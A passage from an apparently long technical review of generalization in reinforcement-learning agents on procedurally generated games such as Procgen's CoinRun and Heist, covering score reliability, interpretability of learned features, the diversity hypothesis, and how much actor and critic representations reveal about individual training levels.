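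The two studies differ on which method works best. Behavioral cloning did best overall in Procgen, even when half the recordings came from a weaker player, whereas Hidaoui and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning generalized better, especially with recordings of mixed quality. So far, the evidence that variety helps is more consistent than the evidence for any ranking of the algorithms.

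### When a small gap means little

In Leaper, the cloned agent scored 2.8 on both its training levels and new ones. An agent that can't see the screen scores 3.0, so the cloned agent had learned nothing useful that could fail to transfer. Similarly, in Plunder, the cloned agent's scores on training and new levels differed by only 0.3 points, but its training score was only 0.8 points above the blind agent's, in a game where a good score is about 30.

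Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own results with 500 levels, where some games have small gaps only because agents do badly on both training and test levels. This undermines any ranking of games by gap, but not results in which the gap closes while the test score rises, as in CoinRun.

### Fixed rules and unsolvable levels

Procgen is deterministic even in Chaser, a maze game like *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the seed determines the enemies' seemingly random choices. Mediratta and colleagues call Chaser highly stochastic, which describes how it looks to an agent that can't predict the enemies' moves from the picture.

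Determinism is a reason to doubt high training scores, which can come from memorized moves, but not scores on unseen levels. Even scores on unseen levels are weak evidence of how an agent would cope if its controls sometimes failed or if the same level played out differently each time.

Unsolvable levels matter less. The designers consider it unlikely that more than 1 percent of a game's levels are unsolvable. At 1 percent, a training set of 200 levels would contain two on average, but about one set in seven would contain none and about one in seven would contain four or more. This variation could change a success rate by about one percentage point, which matters for a claim that a gap has closed completely, but hardly matters for the gaps of 10 to 30 points that agents show with a few hundred levels.

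### Two versions of CoinRun

The original CoinRun painted the agent's velocity onto each frame. The Procgen version does not, so an agent can't tell from a single frame whether it is rising or falling. Cobbe and colleagues say this change makes the game significantly harder. Agents in the original experiment also trained for longer.

The level counts in the original CoinRun table therefore don't carry over to the Procgen version. An agent that generalizes well from 4,000 levels in one may need more or fewer in the other. The overall pattern appears in both versions.

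### How reliable are the scores?

Each of the original Procgen results came from only three or four runs, so luck could have affected them. Chance alone can make runs differ a good deal. Mediratta and colleagues trained three PPO demonstrators per game with identical settings, and in BigFish their recordings averaged 12.0, 14.0 and 6.7 points. In CoinRun the averages were much closer, at 9.2, 9.6 and 9.3.

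Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined what this does to published comparisons. For Procgen, they took six algorithms with 10 runs in each of the 16 games, at the easy setting. Whenever a paper had claimed that algorithm X beat algorithm Y, they estimated the probability that X would score higher in a randomly chosen game:

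P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(X_m > Y_m),

where M is the number of games and X_m and Y_m are the scores of one run of each algorithm in game m. A value of 50 percent means that the claimed winner is no more likely to come out ahead than the loser.

Several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 percent. UCB-DrAC, which automatically picks ways of altering the training images, had a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating PLR, which replays levels the agent can still learn from. This probability ignores the size of an improvement, so an algorithm that does slightly better in every game can score higher than one that does much better in half of them.

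Agarwal and colleagues also criticized the habit of dividing each score by PPO's score in the same game and averaging the results. A few games with very large ratios can dominate that average. They recommended using the normalized scores that the benchmark's designers proposed and reporting a range of plausible values along with the average. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* has 10 runs per method but still divides scores by those of its baseline.

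Their analysis casts doubt on rankings of algorithms and small gains in average score. They didn't re-examine the level-count curves, but there is much less reason to doubt those. The effect is large, it appears in almost every Procgen game, and several groups found it independently in other games. Four runs are weaker evidence for details, such as the exact number of levels at which the training score in one game begins to rise.

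In the usual easy protocol, every run trains on levels 0 to 199, so more runs would show how much luck there is in training but not how much the results depend on those particular levels. An agent whose general skill lets it solve 80 percent of all levels would typically score about 3 percentage points above or below that on a random set of 200, because some sets are easier than others. The original CoinRun experiment allowed for this by drawing new training levels for each of its five repetitions.

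## Does varied training produce interpretable features?

Varied training seems to produce interpretable features in CoinRun, although the main evidence is one small experiment that nobody appears to have repeated. Test scores show how well an agent plays new levels, but not what it relies on to do so. An agent might time its jumps by detecting buzzsaws, or by recognizing a bit of background that happens to come before them in its training levels. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers examine the features in the agent's network. A feature is interpretable if a person can tell what it responds to and make sense of its effect on the agent.

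In the founding study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found object detectors inside a CoinRun agent, then checked whether agents trained on fewer levels also develop such detectors.

### The agent and its network

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, roughly eight times as long as the agents in the first level-count experiment. The agent trained on newly generated levels throughout, and by the end it failed fewer than 1 percent of them.

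They simplified the IMPALA network to make it easier to study, cutting it to five convolutional layers and removing the connections that let information skip layers. The number of layers mattered most. With five, nearly all the features that pick out objects were in the third layer, whereas a deeper network spread them over several layers and mixed them with features that were harder to interpret.

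The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from a single picture. It outputs ten numbers, nine for the actions and one for the critic's value estimate. Since the only reward is the coin, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will get the coin, discounted for the time it will take.

### How the method finds object detectors

The method starts with attribution, which divides the value estimate among the activations (output numbers) of an inner layer, here the third. Let A(x) be these activations for a picture x, and let F be the rest of the critic's computation, so V(x) = F(A(x)). The simplest approach multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which measures how much the estimate would change if that activation rose slightly. This can miss a feature whose effect has leveled off. Suppose a coin detector raises the estimate one for one until its activation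 reaches 1, and has no further effect above that. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so this approach attributes none of the estimate to the detector.

Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so it averages one third. Multiplying that average by 3 gives the detector its full contribution of 1. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the critic's actual estimate minus the estimate it would give if the layer's activations were all zero.

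The third layer has 32 channels, and the next step reduces them to a few directions by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The researchers took a few thousand frames from the agent's play and put the attributions in a table, M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. NMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H.

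Each row of H is a direction, a weighted combination of channels that tend to contribute together. W records how strongly each direction appears at each position. Attributions can be negative, which NMF can't handle, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most directions consisted almost entirely of one channel. Applying NMF to the activations instead could have picked out channels that respond strongly to something that has no effect on the estimate.

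To name each direction, they looked at the parts of frames that activated it most. Some directions responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws or enemies moving left. But the strongest examples can be misleading. One direction's examples all contained buzzsaws, yet it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them.

The resulting display colors each frame to show which directions raise or lower the value estimate, and it helped explain some of the agent's errors. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

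Attributions are harder to read when objects always occur together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, but the second makes the wall look like a hazard.

### Does the agent use the features?

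Hilton and colleagues tested this by removing a feature and watching the agent play. If v is the feature's direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which cancels whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Because v is nearly a single channel, this is almost the same as cutting that channel off from the next layer. They didn't retrain the network. Each agent then played 10,000 levels, with the following percentages of levels failed:

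| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. The second edit also raised failures involving right-moving enemies, probably because enemies can change direction. These results are stronger evidence than the attributions alone, because removing features that the researchers had found through the critic changed what the agent did. The actor and critic share every layer except the last, so both can use the same buzzsaw detector.

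In the last row, the experimenters made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, which then failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. Removing the feature caused only about 39 percent as many extra failures as hiding the buzzsaws did. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about half before it began to damage other abilities. Even in this closely studied network, much of what the agent used to avoid buzzsaws lay outside the features the researchers had identified.

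### The diversity hypothesis

The third layer, where features were easiest to interpret, picks out objects, and the arrangement of objects is what CoinRun's generator randomizes. Hilton and colleagues also found that they needed many training levels to get any interpretable features at all. This led them to the diversity hypothesis: at a given level of abstraction, interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough at that level. (A level of abstraction is a scale of description, such as colors and edges, whole objects, or the rules of the game, and has nothing to do with game levels.)

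The "only if" half means that features won't be interpretable without variety. A feature that makes sense to a person is usually a general one, such as a detector that responds to any coin anywhere. An agent trained on few levels doesn't need general features, because it can earn the reward by relying on accidental details of those levels.

The "if" half of the claim is that enough variety usually produces interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues don't expect this to hold strictly, since a feature must also be useful for the task. An agent has no reason to learn a detector for background clouds, however much the clouds vary. The researchers argue that the claim usually holds because a lack of variety is the most common obstacle to learning general features.

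They saw the same pattern in the other layers. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorized the color combinations that identify them. Its rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers contained hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects. This fits the hypothesis, but people may also find it easier to name a coin than a color combination or a stage of a plan. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the game's rules as widely as its layouts and see whether the later layers became easier to read.

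### Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently rated the eight features that the method found in each agent, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The figures below for unseen levels are averaged over the two agents, and the ratings are averaged over the four combinations of agent and rater.

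| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable, average (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.75 to 52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.25 to 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10 to 21.25 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.75 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.75 to 90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70 to 96.25 |

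Every agent, including those with unreadable features, completed more than 99 percent of its training levels. The interpretability ratings didn't rise in proportion to test performance. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, performance on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the features became no easier to interpret. From 3,000 to 10,000 levels, the average rating almost doubled while test performance rose by 7 points.

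The raters disagreed a good deal. One gave the first agent trained on 100 levels 52.5 percent, and the other gave it 8.75 percent. Neither was consistently more generous. At 3,000 levels, the first rater gave the higher score to one agent and the lower score to the other. Still, the lowest rating for any agent with 10,000 levels or more was 53.75 percent, just above the highest for any agent with 1,000 or fewer, so disagreement between raters can't account for the difference between the two groups.

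Bias is a more serious worry. The raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the value estimate rises more smoothly in agents trained on few levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can make a trend look stronger than it is. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge both flaws and call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The scoring rule also favors the expected result. A feature lost marks if it made background objects relevant to the value estimate, and relying on the background is one of the main ways an agent overfits. The ratings therefore partly measured overfitting, so they should rise as agents generalize better.

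Researchers who study image classifiers have developed a less subjective test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people examples of what activates a feature and asked them to click where it would respond in a new image. They compared six models, using 377 participants who passed quality checks. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking test, so their confidence was a poor guide. The CoinRun raters could have been misled in the same way. The weights of the CoinRun networks are public, including those trained on different numbers of levels, so other researchers could run a clicking test without training new agents.

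The experiment also doesn't separate the number of levels from the amount of practice on each one. If each agent trained for about 2 billion steps, like the main one, agents with 100 levels got about 20 million steps per level, while agents with 100,000 levels got about 20,000. Comparing agents trained on the same number of levels for different numbers of steps would show whether repetition alone makes features harder to interpret.

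### What replaces the object detectors?

The main agent's value estimate rises and falls as coins and hazards come into view. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the estimate rises smoothly through the episode. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this agent had memorized how much time was left in each level.

This would work because discounting makes the coin worth more as the agent gets closer to it. An agent that completes nearly all its training levels can therefore make accurate estimates just by knowing how far along it is. It can learn that a certain arrangement of background tiles comes 100 steps before the end of one level, so it never needs to detect the coin. The features of the 100-level agent did focus on irrelevant background objects, as this account predicts.

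A smooth curve is only indirect evidence of memorization, though. A more direct test measures how much information a representation contains about which training level the agent is in (its level information). An experimenter could also change the background of a training level while keeping the layout. If the 100-level agent's estimates depend on the background, the estimates should become much less accurate.

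Experiments on very small networks show how too little data could produce unreadable features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy models that had to compress their inputs into fewer numbers. The models stored individual training examples when the data set was small, and features that the examples had in common when it was large. A unit that helps store one example would look meaningless to someone searching for a unit that detects coins.

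*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* links the toy models' change from memorizing training examples to learning general features with double descent, in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again. Hilton and colleagues had wondered whether large enough networks might reach interpretable features in this way even without varied training. If so, their hypothesis would be wrong to say that such features arise only if training is varied. The toy models don't settle this because they were not trained to play a game.

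*Facts in Stats* (2025) provides evidence from language models that low variety in training damages the features themselves. Retraining only the last layer of a model trained on text with little variety, this time on varied text, didn't repair its performance. But a model that combined features from varied training with a last layer trained on text with little variety performed perfectly. The experiment measured performance, not whether people could interpret the features. A similar test in CoinRun would freeze the first three layers of an agent trained on 100 levels and retrain the rest on 10,000 levels. If the agent still failed on new levels, its early features would be the cause.

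### Adding variety to the graphics

Hilton and colleagues also tried to make low-level features easier to interpret by varying the graphics. They were using feature visualization, which starts from random noise and gradually changes the image to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. This often produces recognizable textures and parts of objects in image classifiers, but in the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of color in every layer after the first.

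"Understanding RL Vision" retrained the network on a version of CoinRun whose generator also drew new artwork for the objects, and separately tried adding noise to the images. Neither change made the features noticeably easier to interpret. The paper suggests that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that a network can find the objects from a few telltale pixels. Those shortcuts would work on the game's own images but behave unpredictably on the artificial images that feature visualization creates.

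This result counts against the simplest version of the "if" half, that more visual variety makes visual features interpretable. The evidence is weak because the experiment tested only one way of examining features, and the same network had object features that people could recognize from examples. Hilton and colleagues concluded that variety may have to be judged against what the task requires.

That change makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. If interpretable features fail to appear, a defender can always say the training wasn't varied enough for the task. To rule that out, researchers would need to measure variety independently and predict in advance how much is enough. Hilton and colleagues list this as an open question.

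### Later studies of game-playing agents

Later researchers have examined the features of other agents, but no published study appears to compare agents trained on different numbers of levels, as Hilton and colleagues did. The most detailed of these studies, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. It uses a similar five-layer network in Heist, the maze game with a gem and up to three keys, where the agent has to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red. The agent trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels and learned to take the gem almost every time.

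The first layer had channels that each detected one object, as one might expect from the CoinRun results. Five of them could each identify the blue key with more than 90 percent accuracy. In later layers, however, the same channels responded to all four objects (the keys and the gem). The experimenters showed this by replaying one walk through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. A channel's average activation followed almost the same course each time, but changing the object made it higher or lower overall. In the last two convolutional layers, the correlations between these courses averaged 0.96 and 0.93.

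The network still encoded the objects. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, identified the agent's current target with 99 percent accuracy in the fourth layer and 98 percent in the fifth. The information was in the pattern across channels, so a researcher looking for one channel per object would have missed it.

The channels seemed to mark where the agent still had to go. Their activations were strongly negative around objects the agent had not yet collected and rose toward zero as it collected them. One channel's average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. When the experimenters set the activations to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, although all the paths were open. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so the result is good evidence that the agent uses the signal when it plays normally.

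Each channel might mix several features that the right method could separate. To check this, the researcher trained five sparse autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a larger set of numbers, most of which are zero at any one time, so that each number can in principle stand for a single feature. All ten autoencoders, each with four times as many numbers as its layer has channels, showed the same sharing between objects. However, most of the successful tests of individual channels and autoencoder features used activations far outside the normal range, so they are weak evidence of how the network works in ordinary play.

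The Heist agent shows that varied training doesn't always produce a detector for each object. Whether this contradicts the diversity hypothesis depends on what counts as an interpretable feature. "Places still to visit" is a meaningful feature, but it took several experiments to find. The number of targets may also matter, since *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found channels that track the cheese in a game with only one target. The Heist study can't show what a lack of variety would do, because its small network failed to learn the game from the usual 200 to 500 levels. Most of its results come from one saved version of a single agent.

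*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) offers only weak evidence against the "only if" half. Pandev trained five kinds of agent on just 10 CoinRun levels for a million steps. One agent, which earned extra reward for curiosity, increasingly focused on platform edges and objects to collect, according to maps of which parts of the picture influenced its network. But Pandev judged these maps by eye and didn't compare different numbers of levels. The study's measures of how well agents organized their representations come from a separate network trained on the frames each agent encountered, so they partly reflect where the agent went rather than what its own network computed.

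Other researchers have looked for groups of similar situations in Procgen agents' representations. Earlier work used Atari games, where a network may group two frames simply because their pixels match. Generated levels make that explanation less likely, since the same situation can occur against many backgrounds. However, the Procgen method adds a grouping module to the agent and trains the two together, so some of the groups may come from the module, and they don't show what an agent trained without it would learn.

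Sparse autoencoders could also make ratings less subjective. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them on agents that play a game of sorting shapes into buckets under hidden rules. It compares each feature with predefined concepts, such as the chosen shape or bucket, and measures how many relevant decisions the precise features cover. A researcher could do the same with coins and buzzsaws in CoinRun agents, since the game's state includes each object's position. However, this method would miss any feature that nobody had thought to define, such as one for the places a Heist agent still has to visit. These autoencoders are also trained to predict the agent's actions, which encourages them to find features related to behavior. Researchers have found that good scores on automated tests of autoencoders don't guarantee that the features are ones the network learned,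 and they recommend running the same tests on randomized networks as a control.

### Does more data help in image models?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that models trained on 400 million images were no more interpretable than similar ones trained on 1 million. If variety generally leads to interpretable features, the larger collections might have been expected to help. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about units in nine models. With natural images as examples, they were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50 percent.

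Colin and colleagues later found a flaw in this test. When they replaced the most activating examples with images that carried almost no information about the unit, people still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for one model and 54 percent for another, because they could often rule out the wrong answer without understanding the unit. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two models, so small differences between models in the earlier study are unreliable. Colin and colleagues' own clicking test gave no more support than the earlier one to the idea that larger collections help. A standard classifier scored 86, while four newer models of similar size, trained in other ways for more general use, scored between 71 and 80.

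These results are evidence against a simple rule that more data makes features easier to interpret. They are weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a larger set of images is not necessarily more varied. The smaller collection already covers 1,000 kinds of object, which may be enough object variety. The CoinRun ratings also stopped rising after 30,000 levels. Neither study isolates the effect of variety, because the models also differed in how they were trained.

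Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret when they responded to small, well-defined areas of an image. The CoinRun agent's features were also localized. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 percent of the total attribution. If agents trained on more levels develop more localized features, that could explain part of the rise in the ratings.

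## How much do learned representations reveal about individual levels?

Learned representations contain a good deal of information about individual levels when an agent trains on only a few hundred of them. Much of this information comes from the critic, which can predict future reward more accurately if it identifies the level.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. The opening screens show the agent, the bombs and the platform in the same arrangement, but the background is black in the first level and blue in the second. The correct action in both is to move right. However, a trained PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. The goal is worth 10 points, so at the usual discount of 0.999 per step, the opening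 screen has a value of 9.76 in the first level and 9.51 in the second.

A critic that can't tell the two levels apart does best by predicting the average, about 9.64, which is wrong in both levels. It can remove the error by learning that black backgrounds indicate higher values. If the actor and critic share a representation, the actor chooses its moves using features that encode the background, which may lead it to choose badly in a new level.

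To check this, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on six different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. Agents trained on more levels scored better on unseen levels but predicted values less accurately. In one Ninja level, the 200-level agent's value estimate rose almost in a straight line through the episode, much like that of the CoinRun agent that seemed to have memorized the time left. The 10,000-level agent's estimate did not follow this pattern. However, a larger set of levels is harder to memorize and also teaches more general skill, so accurate values and poor generalization could occur together without one causing the other.

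Raileanu and Fergus got better evidence by changing the networks. They gave the actor and critic separate networks, and had the actor's network predict the advantage of each action instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior, and it depends less on the length of the level. After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, these agents scored 62 percent higher than PPO on unseen levels and 31 percent higher on training levels. In four games, the researchers also tried separate networks with the actor's network predicting value, and a single network predicting both value and advantage. Both did worse on unseen levels than the full method, so training the actor's network to predict value does seem to hurt generalization.

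They also tried to remove information about time directly, by penalizing the actor's network when another network could identify from its features which of two frames came first. This raised the test score only from 162.3 to 163.7 percent of PPO's, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Measuring level information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another:

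I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Level information, I(Z;L), is the mutual information between the representation Z of an observation and the training level L that the observation came from. It is zero if Z and L are independent. With 200 equally likely levels, it can't exceed ln 200, about 5.3, which it reaches if the representation always identifies the level. Suppose half of the levels have black backgrounds and half have blue ones, and the representation records only the color. Level information is then ln 2, about 0.69, and the representation narrows the level down to 100 candidates.

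In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured how much level information was in the representations of PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They did this by training a linear classifier to guess the level from the representation. Across games and training methods, agents with more level information had larger generalization gaps and smaller errors in their value estimates, as expected from Raileanu and Fergus's argument.

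Garcin and colleagues then tried to change level information by changing how often the agent played each level. Choosing levels to keep level information low gave the smallest gap of the methods they compared, but it lowered training scores so much that the smaller gap wasn't worth it. Replaying levels where the critic made large errors worked better, raising training scores slightly and test scores more. They argue that this works because a small error can mean the critic has recognized the level, so avoiding such levels gives the agent less practice at recognizing them.

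An agent can still perform poorly when its representation contains little information about individual levels. Methods that generated new training levels reduced this information further, but the new levels differed from the original ones, and agents did worse on the levels the researchers cared about.

### A bound on the generalization gap

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that links level information to the gap:

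Gap ≤ √( (2D²/|L|) × I(Z;L) )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, Z is the actor's representation, and D is large enough that every expected return lies between −D/2 and D/2. Returns in CoinRun lie between 0 and 10, so D = 20 is large enough. With 200 levels and a representation that identifies each one, the bound is √(4 × 5.3), or about 4.6 points. With 10,000 levels, level information can be as high as 9.2, but the bound falls to √(0.08 × 9.2), or about 0.86. The bound falls because the maximum level information grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels, but is divided by the number of levels itself.

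The formula comes from Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, but their version uses the information that the trained policy holds about the whole set of training levels, averaged over random choices of that set. That quantity reflects how well someone who examined the finished agent could work out which levels it had trained on, whereas level information concerns which of those levels the agent is in now.

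If an agent trains on a single level, there is no uncertainty about which level it is in, so its level information is zero and the newer formula allows no gap. Yet agents trained on one level often fail badly on others, as the *Zelda* experiment showed. The figures of 4.6 and 0.86 therefore show how the formula behaves but aren't guaranteed limits. The original bound avoids this problem, but its information term would be much harder to measure, since a researcher would have to train many agents on different sets of levels.

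Bertran and colleagues also describe how recognizing a level can change an agent's behavior. An agent that knows the level can take a running jump, like a human speedrunner, because it remembers that there is no hazard where it will land. In an unfamiliar level, more caution is better. The agent might recognize the level from its background, or because only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, so changing the artwork would not remove every clue.

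Their CoinRun experiment fits this account. Agents trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 points on those levels and 7.47 on unseen ones, while agents trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05. When the agents trained on unlimited levels reached the coin in the 500 levels, they took an average of 4.65 more steps than the agents trained on only those levels, in a game where episodes last 45 to 50 steps. The difference varied a lot from level to level.

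Bertran and colleagues then divided the 500 levels into groups, trained a policy for each group, and used the average of these policies to play. This made a risky jump less likely when only one policy gave it a high probability. The average score on unseen levels rose to 8.23, although these agents still did worse than those trained on unlimited levels.

### What the actor and critic each learn

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* compared shared and separate networks for the actor and critic in PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG), and DCPG, a variant of PPG that trains the critic on delayed value targets. Its Procgen agents followed the easy protocol, with 200 levels. The study also used four continuous control tasks, with distracting videos playing over the agent's view.

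After training, the researchers estimated four kinds of information in each representation. For PPO in Procgen, separating the networks changed them as follows, compared with a shared network:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in, I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation, I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations, I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |
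| Whether two observations are successive, I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |

The critic's representation held more information than the actor's about the level and about how the game unfolds over time, while the actor's held more about actions. On average, level information in Procgen ranged from roughly 2 to 3.5 nats, depending on the algorithm and network. With 2 nats, an observer would still have the equivalent of about 27 equally likely candidates out of 200 levels, and with 3.5 nats, about 6.

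An imaginary assembly line shows why the actor's and critic's representations would differ. An agent inspects items one at a time and accepts or rejects each one, and a level is a particular series of items. The actor only needs information about whether the current item is defective. The critic also needs the number of items left, because each is another chance to earn a reward, and that number depends on the level. A representation that records only the expected future reward is useless to the actor, since it doesn't indicate whether the current item is defective. If the actor and critic are separate networks, they could even learn different proxy goals.

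The fall in the actor's level information didn't appear in all three algorithms. The next table shows how much of the level information in the observations each representation kept:

| Algorithm | Shared network (%) | Separate actor (%) | Separate critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2 | 52.3 | 88.4 |
| PPG | 70.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| DCPG | 77.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 |

The critic retained more level information than the actor in every case, but the actor's share fell clearly only in PPO. It rose in PPG and hardly changed in DCPG. PPG and DCPG also train the actor's network to predict values, which may restore that information.

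The training schedule could also explain some of the difference in the PPO comparison. The shared network made three passes over each batch of experience, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine, and more passes give a network more chance to fit details of particular levels. Network size is less likely to explain why the separate networks scored better, because they also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

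The PPO actor gained value information even though nothing trained it to predict values. The researchers traced this to the situations the agent encountered, which the critic influences because its estimates are used to train the actor. With separate networks, the agent's observations contained more information about value, and the actor kept about 90 percent of it, the same share as before.

### Does value information help the actor?

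Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether learning to predict values helps an agent generalize. Raileanu and Fergus found that shared PPO networks generalized better when they predicted values less accurately, and Garcin and colleagues found the same pattern. But PPG trains the actor's network to predict values, and this improves its scores on both training and unseen levels.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* resolves this by splitting value information into two parts:

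I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [ I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V) ]

The first term is the information the representation gives about value once the level is known. For example, it might show that the agent is close to an enemy. The bracketed part is level-specific information, such as a black background that happens to indicate a short level. Only this bracketed part encourages the actor to recognize levels.

The data may affect how much the actor learns about values and about individual levels. Ordinary PPO learns values from one round of play at a time. PPG stores 32 rounds and trains the actor's network on all of them together, so a shortcut that works in only a few situations is less useful. When the researchers varied the size of these batches, scores and value information in the actor rose only with large, varied batches. Information about individual levels rose mainly because of the extra updates.

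This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only total value information and level information, so the role of general value information in improving the scores is inferred. Other results support it indirectly. Training the actor to predict how the game would change helped PPG and DCPG, which use large batches for this training, but not PPO. Altering the training images, which adds variety, helped all three.

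### Does level information cause poor generalization?

Even a correct upper bound on the gap can't settle this, because an agent's actual gap may be far below it. Reducing level information lowers the bound but doesn't necessarily change the gap.

The results for individual methods are mixed on whether level information harms performance. MICo, a method that arranges representations according to differences in value, raised the PPO actor's share of level information from 52 to 85 percent and generally made agents worse, which is consistent with such harm. But altering the training images improved scores while the PPO actor's share barely changed, from 52.3 to 54.3 percent. Predicting advantages cut the PPG actor's share from 75.5 to 63.3 percent with no noticeable effect on performance.

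Some information about the level is harmless. Suppose half the parts are defective in one assembly-line level and a tenth in another. An actor that records only "accept" or "reject" still reveals something about the level, because "reject" is more common in the first. Yet that actor makes the right choice in every level, including new ones.

The researchers sampled 4,096 observations per agent, or about 20 per level, and estimated information from the distances between each representation and its nearest neighbors. Their results changed little when they varied the number of neighbors or the measure of distance. However, the method sometimes underestimates the information in images, which have thousands of dimensions. It can also miss a clue that only slightly changes a few of the representation's numbers, even though the actor's later layers might still use it.

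In theory, a network that gives every image a different representation loses no information, however it arranges those representations. The estimates are therefore better read as measures of how easily the level can be recognized from the representation. They don't show whether the actor uses that information. A more direct test would be to find the directions that identify levels, remove them from a trained actor, and see how well it plays on new levels. Hilton and colleagues did much the same with the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun.

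### Critics that know the level

If recognizing the level helps the critic but can harm the actor, a researcher could tell the critic which level the agent is in. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) tested this by giving the level's number to the critic but not the actor during training. The critic isn't needed after training, so the finished agent can still play new levels.

A critic that knows the level could make training steadier, as a small example shows. In an easy level, the better of two actions earns 1 and the worse earns 0.9. In a hard level, the same actions earn 0.2 and 0. The two levels look the same to the agent. Once it usually picks the better action, a critic that doesn't know the level predicts about 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. Training then reinforces the worse action in the easy level, because it earns 0.3 more than predicted, and discourages the better action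 in the hard level, because it earns 0.4 less. These errors cancel out on average, and in a simple model the agent still learns the right policy, but less steadily.

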